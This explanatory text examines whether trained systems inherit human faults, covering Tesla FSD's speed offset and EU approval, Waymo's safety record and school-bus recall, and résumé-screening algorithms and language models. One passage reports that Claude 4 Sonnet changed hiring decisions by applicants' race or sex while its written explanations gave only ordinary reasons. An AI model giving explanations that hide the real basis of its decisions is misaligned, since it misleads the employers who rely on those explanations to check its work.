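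According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the authority carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own, reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis, and used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with FSD. It compared cars using FSD with recent Teslas without it, and concluded that FSD's strict monitoring of the driver made it at least as safe as other assistance systems. When the statement was published, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometres with FSD without any relevant incident. That is about 600 kilometres per car, too little to show an effect on fatal crashes, which are rare. The comparison also does not show whether cars using FSD speed less than people do.

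Sweden objected within weeks. In a letter dated 30 April, quoted by Claims Journal, the Swedish Transport Administration told the EU committee that will vote on FSD to reject it unless Tesla removed the system's ability to exceed speed limits. The agency argued that letting automated systems "systematically exceed legal speed limits" could undermine both the law and the safety that automation is supposed to bring.

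Other governments put the responsibility on the driver. An Estonian official acknowledged that speeding was a concern but said Estonia had approved FSD because the driver remains ultimately responsible. Denmark's road authority said that drivers must keep to the limit themselves. According to InsideEVs, Tesla also holds that a person is ultimately in control and can take over at any time.

This settles who is at fault when the car speeds, but it doesn't reduce speeding. Traficom observed in June that speeding is very common in Finland, so it may also be very common among people using FSD. It said that the offset allows intentional speeding, and it examined whether the Dutch assessment had adequately considered drivers who choose a speed far too high for the conditions. A system based on deep learning may struggle in situations that its training did not cover.

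In September 2026, ETSC called on the European Commission and member states to reject two speed-related functions, the Speed Offset and Contextual Max Speed (*Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*). It was also worried about the procedure, because the Commission must propose corresponding changes to UN Regulation 171 if the committee authorises FSD. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* therefore describes the vote as a major policy decision taken behind closed doors. Traficom expects the change to take around two years, after which any manufacturer could use the exempted technology, which could include matching the speed of traffic.

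### Whether matching traffic is safer

According to Traficom, Tesla justifies speeding by arguing that a car keeping strictly to the limit can disrupt traffic when everyone else is going faster. Tesla also argues that drivers need some flexibility when the system misreads a sign and would otherwise go too slowly.

Research supports part of the argument. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre told a UN working group on automated vehicles that greater variation in speed between vehicles on the same road led to more crashes, according to minutes carried by GlobalAutoRegs. A lone car doing 50 among cars doing 60 adds to the variation, and impatient drivers may follow it too closely or overtake it.

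Lower average speeds also save lives, however, as ETSC's estimate for a 1 km/h reduction indicates. An invented example shows how the two effects interact. Suppose the limit is 50 km/h and every driver does 60. If a share *p* of the cars now keep to the limit, then:

average speed = 60 − 10*p*

spread (standard deviation) = 10 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*))

| Cars keeping to the limit | Average speed | Spread |
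|---|---|---|
| None | 60 km/h | 0 km/h |
| 10% | 59 km/h | 3 km/h |
| 50% | 55 km/h | 5 km/h |
| 90% | 51 km/h | 3 km/h |
| All | 50 km/h | 0 km/h |

As more cars keep to the limit, the average speed falls steadily, but the spread of speeds grows until half the cars comply and then shrinks. Matching traffic avoids the growth in spread but keeps everyone at 60 km/h. With 10% of cars at the limit, the average falls by 1 km/h. ETSC estimates that a drop of that size on all EU roads would save about 2,000 lives a year. The greater spread would cancel some of that benefit, but neither source gives figures that show how much. The example also leaves out that a slower car on a single-lane road holds back the cars behind it, which lowers the average further and reduces the spread.

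For now, overall traffic speed would barely change either way. Traficom counted about 6,500 cars in Finland with suitable hardware in June, or 0.24% of the country's passenger cars. If all of them kept to the limit in this example, the average speed would fall by about 0.02 km/h. The extra variation in speed is mainly a risk in the few seconds when a faster driver comes up behind one of these cars.

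Whether such systems keep to the speed limit or match the surrounding traffic will matter more if they become common. Cars that keep to the limit lower the average speed as their numbers grow, while cars that match the traffic leave it where human drivers set it. Once traffic-matching cars make up much of the traffic, they will also be matching one another.

The Joint Research Centre concluded that speed management works better when it applies to all vehicles than when it applies to selected ones. This supports slowing everyone down. Tesla could cite it against a strict limit for its cars alone, but it gives little support to letting new cars keep up with drivers who break the limit. At the same meeting, ETSC's representative argued for assistance systems that enforce the limits they detect.

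The need to match traffic also cannot justify a large offset above the speed limit on an empty road. The justification there would have to be that the system might misread the limit. But a driver who notices the error can press the accelerator, so the car doesn't need standing permission to go 50% over the limit it detects.

### The cut from 50% to 10%

Tesla eventually gave up most of the margin. Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that on 3 November RDW approved changes Tesla had requested, including a reduction in the maximum offset from 50% to 10%. Where the limit is 50 km/h, the highest speed a driver can allow with the offset fell from 75 to 55 km/h.

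The defaults changed too. According to IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, the offset now returns to zero every time the driver starts the car, so a driver who wants FSD to speed must choose it on every trip. The other speed-related functions are off unless the driver turns them on. These changes may matter as much as the lower ceiling, because many people leave settings as they find them. San Vicente (2026) reports in *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* that RDW approved further restrictions later in November, including a requirement to keep hands on the wheel above 130 km/h.

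The changes won over some doubters. Germany had said it would vote for FSD if Tesla renamed it and capped the offset at 10%. The update did both, and the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. Finland recognised the Dutch approval on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026). BriefTea's *Tesla driver-assist system now legal in Finland* notes that the recognition doesn't commit Finland to voting yes at EU level.

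The EU-wide decision is still open. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, says the committee may vote on 15 December. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that nearly a dozen countries have followed the Dutch, and that two earlier meetings ended without a vote. Matta's *Tesla FSD* (2026) reports that the Commission still wants safety changes first. Denmark's road authority expects that if the committee rejects the system, the Dutch approval and the national approvals based on it will lapse after six months.

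### How much of the speeding comes from imitation

Tesla's November software update lowered the permitted excess over the speed limit from 50% to 10%, which shows that the size of the excess was a setting. IT之家 reports that RDW found the change had no adverse effect on how the system works or how the car drives. The American modes also suggest this, since the same product can drive below the limit or well above it depending on what the driver selects. Tesla's designers chose to offer these options and drivers chose to use them, so training data is not needed to explain the resulting speeding.

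Imitation could explain how fast the car drives within the maximum its offset allows. An offset of 10% permits up to 55 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, but the car could do 50, 53 or 55. The network presumably does much to determine which, because Traficom describes the speed as adapting continuously to the situation. If the people in the training clips usually drove a little over the limit when the road allowed it, the network would tend to do the same.

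The evidence for the three conditions of an inherited fault is incomplete. Speeding is common among human drivers, although its frequency in Tesla's selected clips may differ. The trained system also speeds, at least relative to the detected limits in Study 8. The evidence lacks a comparison showing that changing the training data changes the speeding. Tesla could make this comparison by training one version of the network on clips that include speeding and another on clips that don't, then driving both on the same roads with identical settings.

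Musk's account of the stop signs comes closest to such a comparison. If the network stopped properly only after Tesla added footage of complete stops, then the training data determined how it stopped, and the same approach should work for speed. But his account is only a remark made during a demonstration, without measurements from before and after the change.

Other violations are harder to explain as imitation of human drivers. In October 2025, the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into reports that cars using FSD had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road. Few careful drivers habitually do either, so the system more likely misread the scene or met a situation its training had not covered. Tesla's own collision figures cannot be used to determine the cause, because they compare crash rates and don't show which driving habits led to the crashes.

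A fixed maximum speed can limit speeding whatever its cause. With the offset at zero and the traffic-matching function off, the car's maximum is the speed limit it detects. The network's learned tendency to drive faster should then have little effect, as long as the car detects the limit correctly. Tesla has no comparable setting for habits such as following too closely or cutting into a gap, where the right behaviour depends on the situation. To prevent those, it depends much more on choosing good examples of human driving to train the network on.

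## Waymo's crash record and how its training differs

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs driverless taxis. Its software has learned partly from human driving, yet its cars crash far less often than human drivers do. No other driving system offers stronger evidence that a machine can learn from people without inheriting some of their faults.

### The record and the benchmark

By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's safety page puts crashes that caused serious injury or death at 95% below the human benchmark, which works out at about 3 crashes instead of 58. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% lower, at about 183 instead of 1,024. The reduction depends on the type of crash:

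| Injury crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Single-vehicle crashes have almost vanished from Waymo's record. They usually result from the driver's own mistakes, such as speeding, drinking or looking away. Front-to-rear crashes fell least, probably because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

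To build the benchmark, Waymo takes police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, and leaves out freeways. Because some districts are more dangerous than others, it also weights each area by how much its own cars drive there. Data on Waymo's own crashes comes from reports that the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires. Both datasets include crashes regardless of fault and count injuries to anyone involved.

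The benchmark counts crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The second rate is the fair one to compare with a Waymo car's crash rate.

Human drivers don't report many of their crashes to the police, so Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes using a federal estimate that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The 95% figure for serious crashes doesn't include this correction.

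Researchers outside the company have also found a large difference. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to police was 68% below the human rate over about 50 million driverless miles.

Waymo's crash record alone doesn't show how much of it is due to training. A computer can't get drunk or be distracted by a text message, whatever data its developer used. Waymo's cars also have laser and radar sensors, and Waymo designs them to keep to the speed limit, which Tesla does not require of its system.

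### Adding a penalty for collisions

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), a paper by Waymo researchers, explains why training a network only to copy human drivers falls short. The researchers started with more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second clips. Dangerous situations are rare in such data, so a network has few examples of how to handle them. Imitation training also doesn't directly penalise crashes. Driving 30 centimetres to the side of the human driver's path is harmless on an empty road but can cause a collision beside a parked lorry, and a network that only learns to match the driver may treat the two errors much the same.

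They therefore added reinforcement learning, in which a network practises and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score. The combined score was, in simplified form:

score = safety reward + λ × closeness to what the human did

The number λ sets how much weight imitation gets. The safety reward is zero while the car stays at least a metre from other vehicles, and drops by one point for each metre closer, so a gap of 40 centimetres scores −0.6. A similar penalty begins a metre inside the edge of the road and reaches −2 a metre beyond it. Both parts of the score guide the network in familiar situations, but it relies mainly on the reward in unfamiliar ones, where it has little to copy.

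Another model ranked the clips by how likely they were to end in a collision or near miss. Lu and colleagues trained each method on the riskiest 10% and tested it in simulation on separate clips. They counted a failure whenever the car hit something or left the road.

| Training method | Failures, riskiest 1% of clips | Failures, all clips | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
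| Plain imitation | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Safety reward alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation plus safety reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the riskiest clips, the combination failed 38% less often than the better of the two imitation methods. Across all clips it did no better than that method, and it covered less distance, so some of the gain may have come from driving more slowly. The network that learned from the reward alone swerved and accelerated abruptly, and often made little progress.

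These results show that training with a reward can correct errors introduced by copying, which is different from removing human faults. The human drivers presumably crashed in very few of the clips, so most of the failures were probably the network's own errors.

The reward's omissions matter more for inherited faults. It contained nothing about traffic rules, which the network learned only by imitating people. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined method and 40 of the better imitation method. Seven of the combined method's failures involved the car straying into another lane or merging badly, compared with none of the imitation method's. A penalty for coming too close to other vehicles would do little to prevent a rolling stop on an empty street. Lu and colleagues suggest adding obedience to traffic rules to the reward.

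### Waymo's training in 2025 and 2026

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the driving model practises in a simulator, where it receives rewards and penalties for its actions. A second model, the Critic, finds poor driving in the simulator and on the road. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the faults it looks for include traffic violations. Other simulated vehicles now react to the car, whereas in the 2022 experiments they replayed their recorded movements. Waymo also generates scenes too rare to collect on the road, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way (Waymo, 2026).

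A separate layer of software in the car then checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, so it could still block a bad habit that survived training, if its checks cover that habit. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that systems in which one network turns sensor data straight into steering could not meet the company's safety standard. Waymo gains commercially from that argument, because rivals such as Tesla build such systems.

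Waymo used to rely heavily on high-quality manual driving for its training data. Its cars have now driven much further without human drivers than with them, so it trains on that experience too. The Critic picks out poor driving, Waymo generates a better alternative for the model to learn from, and the simulator tests the result. Human habits could still persist, because the earlier models learned from people and any habit the Critic doesn't flag could pass into the next version. Neither post gives figures for how much each part of the process reduces any particular fault.

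Other developers also combine imitation with rewards, as in *SimWAM* (2026). *Apollo World* (2026) describes a model trained with penalties for both collisions and departures from recorded driving, with some imitation continuing throughout training. Recorded drivers therefore still guide the model wherever the other rewards don't apply.

### The school-bus violations

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin repeatedly passed such buses. Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles that December and explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

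Waymo designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. This caused no known problem until a software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. A car that had stopped for a bus could then wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to this behaviour and no collisions. It corrected the software in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

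The violations continued. On 24 November, NHTSA official Topka asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating around school start and finish times, as the Austin district had requested after 19 incidents (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo refused to suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). By late January the district had documented 23 incidents (Education Week, 2026).

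A violation on 12 January had a different cause, according to a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus while it was stopped, four of them before the Waymo did.

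NHTSA reopened the matter in November 2026 with a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. The regulator said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing its software fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had been unimpressed by the company's earlier claims of improvement, pointing out that a large improvement is easier to achieve from a very poor starting point.

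The original fault meets only part of the test for inheritance. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, as people do, but they began doing so when Waymo changed its prediction method. The company attributes the fault to the way that change interacted with a rule it had designed, and nothing in its account suggests that the cars copied human drivers. The January violation involved a human error, but the error was in an answer given to the car in real time, not in its training. The other incidents after the correction may have different causes, which NHTSA has yet to establish.

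### More assertive driving

Waymo's early cars always let the other driver go first when both reached a four-way stop together. They have since become bolder. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, said in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive", which it needed to do to expand in busy San Francisco. He argued that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. Tesla defends its speed margin with a similar argument.

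Katherine Bindley, who reported the story, said in WUKY's radio interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that people had seen Waymo cars change lanes without signalling, and that police in San Bruno had stopped one after it made an illegal U-turn. Waymo told her that it designs the cars to follow the rules of the road and had not intended them to bend any.

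Unsignalled lane changes are the best candidate for an inherited fault, because human drivers make them all the time and at least some of the cars did too. It is unclear whether a change in training data caused them. Waymo could have made the cars bolder with new examples of human driving, a different reward or new rules. Briefly's *Driverless taxis are beginning to react like humans* mentions specialists who drive the cars to train them, so human examples may have played a part. As with Tesla's speeding, finding out would require comparing versions trained with and without those examples. The U-turn is weaker evidence of an inherited fault, since the car may simply have failed to detect the sign.

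### What the critics dispute

The journalist David Zipper (2026) argues in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the crash record proves less than Waymo claims. He notes that the cars had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Waymo's benchmark already excludes freeways and weights the areas where its cars drive, so his objection mainly narrows the range of roads to which the result applies.

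Koopman told Zipper that Waymo's cars drive about half their California miles without passengers, which leaves fewer people in the car to be hurt. That must explain some of the reduction, but it cannot explain most of it. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle were also 82% below the benchmark.

Zipper's case is strongest on deaths. Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though the company was not directly responsible for either. American drivers average about one death per 80 million miles, or 1.6 deaths over the same distance. These numbers are too small to show which is safer. Waymo agrees that it has not driven enough miles to judge fatal crashes separately, and Koopman estimates that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles.

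The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that the evidence points to an 80% to 90% lower risk of serious crashes. Zipper's critics are right on that narrower question, because a drop from 58 expected crashes to 3 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Zipper also expects robotaxis to increase driving, which could raise total crashes even if each mile is safer. At Waymo's current injury rate, its cars would have to drive more than five times the human mileage they replaced before injury crashes increased. But robotaxi trips that replace a train journey or a walk add some risk from the first mile.

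### Why a lower total can hide a fault

A crash total combines many faults, so it can fall while one of them gets worse. Suppose people have 100 crashes over some distance: 90 from drinking, speeding and inattention, and 10 from failing to give way. A system that eliminates the first 90 but fails to give way twice as often would have 20 crashes, 80% fewer than people.

A fault that rarely causes a crash may not affect the crash total. The school-bus behaviour that led to the recall caused no collisions, so Waymo's crash figures would have been the same without it. It still put children at risk, and a child would probably have been injured if it had been repeated enough times.

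The total can also hide a fault introduced by a software update. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" for incident data after major software changes. Waymo replies that splitting up the mileage makes statistical differences harder to detect. That is a problem for serious crashes, which are rare, but less of one for traffic violations, which are more common. The August 2025 release supports Koopman's point, because years of safe driving by earlier versions could not have shown how it would handle school buses.

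Koopman expects the public to compare robotaxis with human drivers incident by incident, whatever the overall statistics show. For school buses, the useful figure is the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Waymo's safety board considered how often people pass buses illegally before it decided on the recall, but the recall report includes no rate for human drivers or Waymo's cars. Austin's school district is well placed to measure both because, according to School Transportation News, all 519 of its buses have cameras that record human drivers as well as Waymo's cars.

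## Screening job applicants

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) cites research in which recruiters for software jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. An algorithm can judge every applicant instantly, consistently and without fatigue, and it can draw on far more past cases than any recruiter has seen. Its advocates also promise objectivity, according to *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). Goldberg's formulas make the promise of consistency easy to believe, but objectivity is harder to achieve because recruiters share some of their preferences.

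### How much human recruiters discriminate

Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, measured racial discrimination in hiring by sending 83,643 invented applications to 108 of the largest American companies between 2019 and 2021. They chose up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county, and sent most jobs four pairs of applications, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively white name on the other. They assigned schools, work histories and ages at random, so a difference in the average response had to come from the names.

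Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap of about 2.1 percentage points appeared in 12 of the experiment's 13 months. White applicants received 9% more callbacks than Black applicants, a smaller difference than the 36% typical of earlier American experiments. Kline and colleagues suggest that very large employers may discriminate less than others.

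The gap also varied between companies. The worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and 23 companies can be identified with high confidence as discriminating. Companies that handled recruitment centrally had much smaller gaps, which is some evidence that standard procedures help.

Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The racial gap favoured white names at almost every company, and the results are consistent with all 108 favouring them at least slightly. The averaging argument implies that a model trained on the pooled decisions of all these companies would lose most of the preferences about sex and keep the racial one, while a model trained on one company's decisions could keep both.

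### Amazon's résumé tool

Amazon built a tool for screening applicants that learned from about a decade of applications to the company. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had scrapped the tool because it discriminated against women. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "captain of women's crew team".

A model can therefore penalise women even if it has no field for the applicant's sex, much as the St George's program inferred race from surnames. Deleting words that obviously indicate sex leaves subtler ones. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) cites a finding that women more often write "cared" or "volunteered" on their résumés, while men more often write "repaired" or "competed". Li and colleagues mention an audit of another company's screening model, whose two most favoured features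 were being called Jared and having played lacrosse at school. Playing lacrosse probably has little to do with how well someone works, but it is linked to social class, which may have helped past applicants get hired.

### A model trained on job offers

Amazon's experience suggests that a model trained on a company's hiring history will repeat the patterns in it. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) tested this in a field experiment and found more encouraging results.

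A large company trained a model to screen applicants for software engineering jobs at one location. The training data covered four years and several hundred thousand applications, with more than a million possible clues from each résumé, most of them words and phrases. The model generally had no access to names or demographic details. It was trained to predict whether an applicant eventually received a job offer. That outcome depended on two human judgements, because a recruiter had to grant an interview and the applicant then had to pass it. The developers counted everyone the recruiters rejected as a failure. Rambachan and Roth's analysis suggests that this choice should preserve the recruiters' bias.

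The model scored about 40,000 new applicants and approved around 800 who it estimated had at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random half of the 800 automatically received an interview. The other half went to human recruiters as usual, along with everyone the model had not approved. Recruiters, interviewers and applicants did not know about the experiment.

Recruiters interviewed about half of the approved applicants anyway. Automatic interviews added another 30 in every 100, all of them people whom recruiters would have rejected, usually for a lack of qualifications. The remaining 20 or so withdrew. Cowgill could then work out how the extra people performed:

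pass rate of the extra applicants = extra job offers ÷ extra interviews

Applicants whom only the model had approved passed in 37% of cases, making them 14% more likely to pass than those whom the recruiters had also approved. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer and were more productive once hired, although the measure of productivity, lines of code added and deleted, was crude. They were more likely than the recruiters' choices to be women, members of racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges, or people without a referral or previous experience.

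### Why inconsistent recruiters make better training data

Cowgill explains the result with a theory in which the recruiters' inconsistency is useful. Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses between two applicants and can interview only one. The applicant from a familiar background has a 20% chance of passing the interview, and the one from an unfamiliar background has a 40% chance. The recruiter is biased towards the familiar applicant, but mood, distraction or the weather sometimes tips the decision the other way. The model sees only who got an offer:

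offer rate, unfamiliar background = share of times chosen × 40%

offer rate, familiar background = share of times chosen × 20%

| Recruiter chooses unfamiliar applicant | Offer rate, unfamiliar | Offer rate, familiar | Model always chooses | Interviews passed, recruiter | Interviews passed, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 20% | Familiar | 20% | 20% |
| 30% of the time | 12% | 14% | Familiar | 26% | 20% |
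| 40% of the time | 16% | 12% | Unfamiliar | 28% | 40% |

The model switches to the better but unfamiliar applicant once the recruiter chooses that applicant more than a third of the time. Below that point the model does harm, because it removes the random variation in the recruiter's choices that gave some unfamiliar applicants a chance. A model trained only on the interview decisions would switch only if the recruiter chose the unfamiliar applicant more than half the time, and would then just be copying the recruiter's usual choice.

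Goldberg's formulas copied people's judgements and benefited from cancelling the random variation in them. A screening model trained partly on results also learns from that kind of variation, because recruiters who decide erratically sometimes accept applicants they would normally reject, and the results show how those applicants do. Once the company relies on the model, it stops accepting such applicants by chance and no longer collects those results.

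The theory also implies that some bias remains unless recruiters choose completely at random. Even in the last row, the model learns that unfamiliar applicants are a third more likely to get an offer, when they are actually twice as likely to pass. If the interviewers are prejudiced too, erratic screening may not correct for their prejudice. A model that matches past decisions closely is also more likely to have preserved a bias, since close matches are possible only when the recruiters were consistent. By that reasoning, Franglen's 90–95% correlation at St George's should have raised suspicions of bias.

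An important limit of the experiment is that the model could only add interviews. Nobody lost one because of a low score, so the results do not show who would suffer if the company let the model reject people. The experiment also covered only one type of job at one company. Still, comparing the model with recruiters was a fairer test than inspecting the model alone would have been. Cowgill points out that a model can count inexperience against applicants and still help inexperienced people, if the recruiters it replaces penalise inexperience more.

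### Applicants whose results nobody knows

Selective labels affect any attempt to train or test a screening model on results, because there are no outcomes for people who weren't selected. Li and colleagues studied a Fortune 500 firm hiring for consulting, financial analysis and data science, where recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés. At that rate, about 4,400 of the 88,666 applications made between January 2016 and April 2019 would have led to an interview, and the company does not know how the rejected applicants would have done.

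A screening model learns little about the kinds of people the company rarely interviews, and nobody can easily check whether it was right to reject them. If it gives a good applicant a low score and the company rejects the applicant as a result, no record of the mistake exists.

Li and colleagues compared two ways of choosing whom to interview. Both models estimated the chance that an applicant would be hired if interviewed, and both updated their estimates as new results came in. Neither was trained to copy the recruiters' choices of whom to interview. The standard model picked the applicants with the highest estimates. The exploring model picked those with the highest optimistic estimates:

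exploring score = estimated chance of being hired + allowance for uncertainty

Suppose two applicants each have an estimated 10% chance. The first resembles thousands of past interviewees, so the estimate is accurate to within one percentage point, and the exploring score is 11. The second resembles only a few dozen, so the estimate could be off by five percentage points, and the score is 15. The exploring model selects the second applicant for an interview and learns more from the result.

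| Who chose | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models would have found far more people the company wanted to hire, and both would have interviewed more women than the recruiters did. But the standard model would have cut the share of interviews going to Black and Hispanic applicants by more than half, to a figure close to their share of the people the company hired, which was under 5%. The exploring model's hiring rate would have been five percentage points lower than the standard model's, but Black and Hispanic applicants would have received almost six times as large a share of the interviews.

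The hiring rates for the models are estimates, because the models would have interviewed many people whom the recruiters rejected. Li and colleagues made the comparison in three ways, first by looking only at people the company had interviewed. Among them, applicants with high scores from either model were much more likely to be hired. Li and colleagues also built a third model that did copy the recruiters' choices, and its scores had almost no relationship with who was hired, or if anything a slightly negative one.

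The second method produced the hiring rates in the table. It gives extra weight to interviewed people who resemble those the recruiters usually rejected. If recruiters interviewed 5 of 100 similar applicants, each of the 5 stands in for 20. This works only if recruiters did not pick those 5 for good reasons missing from the data. That assumption is reasonable here because recruiters never met the applicants and saw little beyond the standard online form.

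The third method checks that assumption. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were stricter than others. If recruiters could spot promise that did not show up in the data, the applicants who got past a strict recruiter should have done better in interviews, but they did not.

The recruiters at this company saw almost nothing that was missing from the data, which also helps explain why the standard model did not favour Black and Hispanic applicants. The reversal in Rambachan and Roth's example depended on an interview result that the data omitted.

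Both models treat the company's eventual decision to hire as the measure of a good applicant, so they would learn any prejudice that interviewers have. Li and colleagues had performance ratings and promotion records for only a small group of employees. In that group, the two models' scores correlated more closely with later success than those of the model that copied recruiters. The exploring model may also be unfair, because it can favor an applicant partly for belonging to a group the company knows little about. A version without access to race, ethnicity or sex still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants for interviews than the recruiters had.

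The studies of these two companies show that a hiring history does not determine which applicants a model will favor. Cowgill's model helped people from unusual backgrounds even though its target included the recruiters' decisions. The standard model in *Hiring as Exploration* was less favorable to Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters were, but changing the rule for choosing applicants reversed this without altering the historical data.

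### Language models that preferred white names

Employers can now screen résumés with a large language model that was not trained on their hiring records. The model learns from general text, so any preference it has must come from that text, later training or how someone uses it. Researchers test for a preference as Kline and colleagues did, by changing the name and keeping the rest of the résumé the same.

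Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn a document into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two documents are. A recruiter could use such a model to find the résumés closest to a job description. The researchers used 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and put different names at the top of the résumés. For each job, they selected the closest 10% of résumés and checked whether the names appeared in equal numbers.

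White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Male names had the advantage in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%. Black men did worst, and white men had the advantage over them in every occupation and with every model.

These results, which resemble human discrimination, depend heavily on which names the researchers chose. In the main tests, the white names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the American population. When Wilson and Caliskan repeated the comparison with white names that were equally rare, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of the tests and white names in 22.2%.

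The models may therefore have been reacting largely to how common a name was in the text. That would still harm Black applicants, because their names are rarer there. But it would differ from a recruiter's prejudice, and a developer would need a different remedy. Differences between groups became more common when the researchers cut the résumés down to a name and a job title, presumably because the name then made up more of the document.

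### Language models that preferred Black names

Karvonen and Marks found the opposite preference in chat models. They gave the models real résumés from information technology workers, told them not to discriminate, and asked whether to interview each applicant. In a simple version of the task, this instruction kept the racial gap to about 2 percentage points or less in four openly available models.

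The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, three leading commercial models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) selected Black applicants for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white applicants with the same résumé. The gap for Mistral Small, one of the open models, grew from 2 points to 11. The largest gap in any experiment was 12 points, and every gap favoured Black applicants over white applicants and women over men.

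The preference remained about as strong when Karvonen and Marks deleted every phrase about welcoming people from all backgrounds from the Meta careers page text, though such phrases could have prompted it. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of applicants.

The researchers looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed. None of its written explanations mentioned race or sex, so an employer who read such explanations to check for discrimination would find only ordinary reasons for accepting or rejecting people.

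Removing names would not solve the problem either. The models also favoured applicants who belonged to an alumni group from Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those with a link to Georgetown or Emory.

Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models from the inside. A language model represents what it reads as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and took the difference as a direction that tracks race. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint along that direction:

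new activations = old activations − (position along race direction − midpoint) × race direction

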